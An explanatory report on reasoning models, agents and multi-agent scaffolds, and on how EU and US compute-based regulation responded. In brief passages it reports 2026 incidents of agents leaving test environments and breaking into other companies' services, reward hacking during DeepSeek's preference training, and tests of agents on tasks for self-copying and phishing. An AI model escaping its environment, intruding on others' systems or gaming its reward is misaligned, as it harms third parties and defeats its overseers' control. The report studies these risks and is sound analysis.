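# Reasoning Models, Multi-Agent Scaffolds and Regulators' Concern about General-Purpose AI

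## What reasoning models, agents and multi-agent scaffolds are

General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, from translating a letter to writing a program, and companies build them into many different products. Most of the well-known ones are language models, which take in text and produce text. Since late 2024, two developments have changed what people can do with them. Developers trained language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, producing what are called reasoning models. Programmers also wrapped models in software that lets them use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A model that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is an agent, and the software around it is a scaffold. A multi-agent scaffold lets several agents divide a task, exchange messages or check one another.

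A chatbot of 2023 could do harm mostly through text that a person read and acted on. With an agent, software carries out the commands that the model writes, often before anyone has read them. In early November 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions about agents that had left their test environments and entered other companies' services. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A few mechanical facts about how these systems run explain much of how risk changed between chatbots and agents, and why that change pushed governments to act.

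### From language model to reasoning model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers feed it examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples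 or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check of whether a sum or a piece of code is correct. Developers use automatic checks of this kind to train reasoning models.

Both stages count towards training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model. Inference compute is the computing the finished model uses to handle each request, and it grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. The difference matters for regulation based on computing power because a developer can add up training compute before release, whereas inference compute depends on how much each later user is willing to spend.

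For most of the past decade, larger training runs brought most of the gains in ability. In 2025, many of the biggest gains came instead from post-training and from extra computing at the moment of use. Developers were still building bigger models. The *International AI Safety Report*'s first Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that the four largest training runs up to then all produced models published that year.

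Earlier models answered at once with the most likely continuation of the text they were given. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text leading to its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier partial results. The 2026 edition illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube", then justified the answer by saying that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning system went through the riddle line by line, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

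Whether this counts as "reasoning" is disputed. The 2025 update uses the term only for the observable change in how models process information. It also reports one study in which reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity even with ample computing power, and another in which scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. This brittleness matters more to a regulator than the name, because a system that solves a hard problem may fail a reworded version of it.

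### One fault, four set-ups

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop's accounting program leaves out the sales from the last day of every month because one comparison in its code is wrong. The code counts only the days before the last day of the month, when it should include the last day too.

When a programmer uses a model that answers at once, she pastes the faulty function into a chat window and the model writes a corrected version of 300 tokens. The correction may well be right if the mistake is in the pasted lines, but the model has no access to a mistake in another file. The programmer reads the correction, copies it into the program and runs the tests, so nothing affects the shop's accounts until she acts.

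A reasoning model gets the same input. Before giving the same 300-token answer, it writes 6,000 tokens in which it tries the function on 30 April and 31 January, finds the missing day, and rejects a first fix that would have failed for February. In total, it writes about 21 times as much text. The model still can't access the program, and its answer doesn't affect the accounts unless the programmer uses it. Reasoning gives her a better chance of getting a correct answer to a hard question, but it does the same for someone with a harmful question. The programmer may also be able to check the model's written reasoning, if the provider shows it.

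The programmer can also give the job to an agent, by typing that the monthly totals are wrong and asking for a repair. The scaffold passes this request to the model along with a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model's reply names a tool and the input for it. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After forty rounds, the agent has reproduced the fault, changed the comparison, run the tests, repaired something the first change broke, and written a summary. It has produced 40,000 tokens, and it had access to whatever the scaffold's account could reach, which might include the live sales database or the open internet.

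The programmer looks only at the start and at the end. She could set the scaffold to ask permission before every command, but forty interruptions would use up much of the time she hoped to save. Because of this trade-off, Bengio and colleagues judge that agents pose heightened risks, since people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Small errors also compound over long chains of steps. If each step goes right 99% of the time and mistakes are never corrected, forty steps all succeed with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. A real agent does better than this when a failed test exposes the mistake, and worse when a false assumption at an early step goes unnoticed.

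In the last set-up, a lead agent divides the request among four worker agents. One reproduces the fault, one searches the rest of the program for the same mistake, one writes new tests and one reviews the repair. Each is a separate running copy of a model, possibly the same model with different instructions. If every worker takes 40 steps and the lead agent 20, the job takes 180 calls and 180,000 tokens, 600 times the text of the instant answer. It needn't take much longer than the single agent, since the workers can run at the same time. The programmer still looks twice, but the workers now follow the lead agent's plan, and a wrong assumption in it reaches all four of them before she sees anything. Multi-agent scaffolds come in many designs, which fail in different ways.

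| Set-up (illustrative numbers) | Model calls | Tokens written | What the software can reach | When a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers at once | 1 | 300 | The pasted text | Before any change to the program |
| Reasoning model | 1 | 6,300 | The pasted text | Before any change to the program |
| One agent with tools | 40 | 40,000 | Files, command line, perhaps the internet | At the start and after 40 steps |
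| Lead agent with four workers | 180 | 180,000 | The same, through five agents at once | At the start and after 180 steps |

Reasoning improves the quality of the model's output. The scaffold gives the model access to the program and lets it work for a long stretch without a human check, and the company that writes the scaffold may have had no part in training the model. The same reasoning model, with the same weights and training compute, could appear in all of the last three rows. An evaluator who tests it only in a chat window learns rather little about what it can do with a command line and four helpers. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for trying to bring out what a model can do by using prompts, tools, scaffolds and inference compute.

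### Model and system in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes AI models from the systems that contain them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. In the accounting example, the reasoning model is part of two systems, one with the chat window and one with the agent's scaffold.

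The distinction determines which regulator is responsible. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it also supervises systems that a provider builds on its own model and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities enforce the rules for other systems. So if a laboratory sells a coding agent built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a small firm in Lyon builds a coding agent on the laboratory's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent.

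The rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems also take effect on different dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If an agent sorts job applications in late 2026, the provider of its underlying model already has binding duties, but the strictest requirements for the agent itself are still a year away.

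The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a working description of agents as software that can take in and process input from its environment and, on that basis, execute actions that may affect the environment, for example by issuing function calls. "Agentic AI" sometimes means a more complex arrangement of several agents, though usage is unsettled. The Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the existing definitions in Article 3(1) and Article 3(63) cover it. In April 2026, Virkkunen similarly said that the rules cover agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

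Being an agent still has legal consequences. The Act places its heaviest model duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must manage their risks, including those from agentic use.

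The Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary", and that caution seems right. The two definitions fit a single agent well, but they fit less well when agents built on models from several providers work together and the harm arises from the combination. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute how far the Act applies when agents in testing break into outside organisations. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a narrower category for consumer law, which is not yet binding. Its draft Digital Fairness Act would define an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, take decisions with legal effect for its user, such as concluding a contract, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

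### Who speaks, and with what force

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to send providers of general-purpose models formal requests for information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, and to evaluate a model itself if the replies are inadequate. Mondaq reports that it sent the first such requests on 29 August 2026. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet their legal duties. In the United States, individual states can pass and enforce binding laws, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several were also investigating the agent incidents.

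The UK AI Security Institute tests models and gives advice but issues no binding rules. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works the same way. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had the name used in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre measures what models can do, helps industry write voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). One product of its partnerships is a 600-question chemistry test that measures how much models help with work that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's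 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Advice of this kind depends on staff, money and independence, and the American centre is short of staff and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings could disappear out of deference to the industry, while others expect the centre to gain standing and perhaps funding.

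The *International AI Safety Report* summarises what research has established about AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards. More than 100 experts contribute, along with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report has no legal force and recommends no policy, but governments cite it because so many of them took part. It uses "systemic risk" to mean harm that results from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as lost jobs, while the AI Act gives the term a different meaning. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. Its statement that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, therefore predates the agent incidents of 2026.

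## 2023 to mid-2024: rules tied to training compute

Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington wrote their first rules for general-purpose models in 2023 and early 2024, when the most reliable way to get a better model was to train a bigger one. Researchers had fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that relate training compute to model performance. If capability grows with compute, and danger grows with capability, a government can use the size of a training run to identify, before any testing, the few models that need attention.

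Recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act* prints alongside the articles, describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Training compute was a convenient approximation, though, because developers have to plan large runs and reserve the computing in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished or nearly finished model and an evaluator who knows what to look for. A high threshold would also spare universities and small firms, because very few companies could afford such large runs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain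 et al., 2023) cites an estimate of around $50 million for the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Working out the size of a training run

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights) and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out smaller computations that hardly alter the total for a large model.

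Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same formula, the run passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through.

The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that amount, and Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because even a small model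 could be dangerous in that field. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Common estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European threshold. The American threshold was meant for models that nobody had yet built.

The formula also shows what training compute fails to measure. A developer who doubles the parameters and halves the tokens gets the same C, but quite possibly a worse model. The formula counts good text and junk equally. It also has no term for inference compute, an omission that became a serious problem for the thresholds once reasoning models arrived.

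### Article 51 and Annex XIII

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Benchmarks and other technical tests can establish that a model meets the standard. The law presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

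The presumption puts the burden on the provider, which under Article 52 must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of some specific characteristic, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument poorly supported. Early notice matters most for a model like Llama, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, because a provider can do much less about a model once others have copies. For the same reason, the Act's exemptions from documentation duties for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

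The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above the threshold. Annex XIII lists what it has to take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
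- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the internal market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it
- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so in principle the provider of a model trained with half the threshold's compute could face the full set of duties because the model works well as an agent. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

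In practice, the presumption is much easier to apply than the power to designate, because a provider can check its own compute against the threshold, while the Commission has to notice a model, collect evidence and make the case for designating it. Access to tools is also an awkward criterion, because a downstream firm may add the tools months after release. Lawmakers partly acknowledged this in recital 111, where they wrote that a model's full capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market or deployers use it. They also told the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress made that necessary.

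The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment did not change this part of the law. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page marks new and amended passages, but marks none in the article itself, and the compute threshold is still 10²⁵. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists the same seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the wording on autonomy and tools.

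The amendment mentions agents elsewhere, in a new Annex XIV. The annex lists codes that bodies certifying high-risk systems use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", but it does not affect whether a model counts as having systemic risk.

### The first agents

While lawmakers were settling these thresholds, programmers were already trying to turn language models into agents. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in October 2022, supplied the basic loop, which is essentially the same as the accounting agent's. Its prompt showed a language model a few worked examples that alternated short written thoughts with actions, such as searching Wikipedia. The model then wrote its own thought and action, and a small program ran the search.

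AutoGPT extended the loop to open-ended goals in the spring of 2023. It gave GPT-4 access to the internet and prompted it to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in memory and carry them out. That April it was the top trending project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

GPT-4 was much better at starting long jobs than at finishing them. OpenAI had trained it to continue text and answer people in a chat, which gave it little practice at noticing that a step had failed and trying something else. The standard version could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the 40,000 tokens that the accounting agent produced would have had to be summarized or stored elsewhere, and details got lost in the process. Errors also compounded faster. If each step goes right 95% of the time, instead of the 99% assumed earlier, the chance of forty good steps in a row drops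 from 67% to 13%.

Researchers tried to fix these weaknesses by changing the scaffold. An agent called Reflexion had GPT-4 look at the outcome of its last attempt, write down how it could have done better and read that note before trying again. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working code to a library and used it to build more complicated actions. In another experiment, simulated characters kept memories, which a model rated for importance and summarised from time to time. The researchers specified only that one character wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party, and the others spread invitations over two simulated days and turned up together.

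Results on practical tasks were poor. In 2023 tests described by Davidson and colleagues, Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents tasks that an AI system might need to do to copy itself and survive on its own. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a file system for a password, but none could do the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

SWE-bench, a benchmark published in October 2023, produced similar results for programming. It consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python software projects. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them, or about 45. The model received a description of each problem and some files that a search program had selected, and had to write the whole fix in one attempt, without an agent loop and without running anything. The score reflects both how weak the model was at this work and how little help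 it had.

### An early warning about cheap improvements

In December 2023, when the American order was new and the AI Act was nearly settled, Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They estimated how much additional training compute, the measure regulators were using, would produce the same improvement. They sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training.

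Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the technique, and a plain model would need an estimated C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C. The researchers relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a minimum. When a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the gain must be at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

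A clear example is Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters that was trained a little further to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on these questions was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. By the formula 6ND, the extra training took around 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

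| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Compute per request, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting: asking for intermediate steps | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that explores several actions at each step | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 times |
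| Verifier: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Same |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, though Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the individual figures are unreliable. The largest model in the chain-of-thought comparison was trained on too little data for its size, which made the technique look better than it was, and newer models showed smaller gains. A very large gain may only mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. Developers also tend to publish the comparisons that favor their method. The researchers expected diminishing returns from combining several techniques on one task, but they didn't have the data to check.

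The measure doesn't work for full agents. A plain language model can't browse the web or run code no matter how long its developer trains it, so there is no C′ to compare with.

Even a discounted gain matters for a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU figure, then adds a technique that improves some tasks as much as five times the training compute would. On those tasks, the model now performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the technique needed 0.1% more training, the legal total rises to only 5.005 × 10²⁴, because recital 111 counts fine-tuning before deployment. If it was a prompt or a scaffold, the total stays the same. The model isn't equivalent overall to one above the threshold, because it has improved only on some tasks, but that does little to reassure a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

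The warning also concerned cost, because further training typically took less than 1% of the original compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train, that would be under $500,000 and sometimes under $5,000. Far more people could therefore afford to improve an advanced model than to train one, and monitoring large chip clusters wouldn't detect them.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should test a model with the best tools, prompts and scaffolds available, and treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, so that precautions start before a model reaches the level that causes concern. Anthropic already had a rule of this kind, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated its warning level as reached when the model passed half the tasks. The researchers also wanted providers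 to watch how customers used their models and cut off risky enhancements.

### A model that advises and a person who acts

Most of the dangers that lawmakers listed in recital 110 involve someone using a model to do deliberate harm. The model might make it easier to design or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, find a weakness in software, or produce disinformation in bulk. Training compute is a reasonable first filter for these risks, since much of the information a model can provide is fixed by the time its training ends.

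The same recital also covers models that control physical systems, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models. Some evidence supported this concern. In 2023 Boiko and colleagues connected several instances of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Given a single instruction such as "Synthesize ibuprofen", their agent could search the web, plan a procedure and write code for a robot that handles liquids. However, this was a narrow system in a prepared laboratory, and the general-purpose agents of the time were much clumsier. One agent in Kinniment's tests researched a person online and drafted a phishing email to them, but the email had several critical mistakes that a human fraudster would have had to fix.

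## September 2024 to early 2025: models trained to reason

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced o1-preview, the first of a series of models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". Users could already ask a language model to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that Davidson and colleagues had studied a year earlier. OpenAI trained the model to produce useful steps on its own, but kept the details private. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and published a detailed account of how it was trained.

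### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model fresh from pre-training. They first built an experimental model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, and gave it no human examples of reasoning to copy. Each training step had four parts:

1. The training software picks 32 questions that a program can mark, in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic.
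2. The model writes 16 separate answers to each question. Every answer contains a chain of thought and a final result, and the answers differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
3. A program checks the final results. It compares a number with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on test cases. A correct result earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout.
4. An algorithm compares the 16 rewards for each question and adjusts the model's weights, so that answers which did better than the rest of their group become more likely.

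The researchers ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. No person wrote or graded the reasoning in any of them.

The comparison in the fourth part uses a quantity called the group-relative advantage. If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards of the 16 answers, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. (If all 16 follow the layout, that reward adds the same amount to each and drops out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. A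 chain of thought that reaches the right number through a bad argument earns as much as a sound one.

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the answers are correct. It gets +3.87 if it is the only correct one out of 16, but +0.26 if 15 are correct. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

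The full update has two brakes. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximise

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the new model's probability of writing answer i divided by the old model's. The clip function limits this ratio to a range set by ε, so once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further brings no more benefit in that update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The researchers set a light penalty of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

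R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its chains of thought grew longer as training went on, although the researchers did not reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy and length both jumped after training step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

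The run took 512 chips about 198 hours. Guo and colleagues put its cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out the base model, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula 6ND, a third of the EU's threshold. (DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so N is 37 billion.)

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers began with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. They then collected about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. In a separate test on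 a smaller model, the reward for staying in one language slightly lowered programming scores.

No program can mark an essay, so in the last round the researchers had a second neural network estimate which reply people would prefer. Long training against this network led to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The network's ratings kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used these ratings only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly explains that such ratings come last because they become usable only once checkable tasks have made the model's reasoning solid. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct.

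### Longer chains and more attempts

A user can use extra inference compute on a reasoning model in two ways. The model can write a longer chain of thought, in which later steps may correct earlier ones, or it can write several separate answers, and a person or program picks one.

R1 writes more for hard problems than for easy ones without being told to, though Guo and colleagues still saw it write far too much about simple questions. More text does not always help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares two settings of a later OpenAI model, o3, on puzzles it solved at both. The higher setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. Answers that took longer were also more often wrong, but harder puzzles take longer, so the extra length may not have caused the mistakes.

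The value of separate attempts follows from a short calculation. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that answers correctly one time in ten (p = 0.1) would produce at least one correct answer in 20 attempts (k = 20) about 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

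The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Attempts by the same model share the same weights and therefore many of the same gaps, so real gains usually fall short of it. Suppose the 10% is an average across problems, where the model has a 0.2 probability of solving half of them on each attempt and never solves the other half because it lacks some necessary fact. Twenty attempts will then almost always solve the problems in the first half and never those in the second, for a total of 49%.

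Someone also has to recognise the right answer. A user who picks one of the 20 at random has only a 10% chance of being right. A majority vote works if the correct answer is the most common one, but with p = 0.1 only about two attempts in 20 are right, and five attempts with the same wrong answer would outvote them. Voting helps more when the model is already good. It raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, for example. An automatic check is better than voting because one correct attempt is then enough. Programmers can run their tests, and an attacker trying to break into a computer also finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but a chemist may need weeks in a laboratory to test 20 proposed syntheses.

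The same arithmetic helps in training. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer 81% of the time, and that answer gets a large advantage. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn something a model does occasionally into something it does reliably, but it has no correct answers to reward if the base model never succeeds.

### o1, o3 and R1

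OpenAI assessed o1 under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for measuring dangerous abilities. The framework's grades were low, medium, high and critical, according to Sherwood News. OpenAI rated o1 low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. OpenAI found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but held that it did not enable non-experts to create one. OpenAI was judging its own product, and no law required it to do so.

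DeepSeek's comparison of four models shows roughly where the new training helped. V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them comes mostly from post-training. The o1 figures are OpenAI's own.

| Test (scores in %) | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, share of human contestants beaten | 23.6 | 96.6 | 58.7 | 96.3 |
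| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 38.8 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 38.2 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1 improved on V3 most in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check answers quickly. It improved much less on obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them. It also improved little at repairing real software. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests take a long time to run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 50.8% on software repair, higher than both o1 and R1.

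OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. The result that drew most attention was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. People find them easy, but language models had made almost no progress for years: GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 puzzles that its testers had kept out of public view:

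| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle, at prices revised later | About $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

In both columns, each attempt comes to about 56,000 tokens. The extra computing therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones, and using about 170 times as much raised the score by 12 percentage points. A person would have solved a puzzle for roughly $5. OpenAI did not explain how o3 chose among its attempts, and ARC Prize guessed that a second model rated them.

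However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI sold from April 2025 was also a different model that used less computing power. It scored 41% on the same test at its low setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A regulator relying on the December figures would have overestimated the product by a wide margin, although those figures did show what OpenAI could already do when it spent enough.

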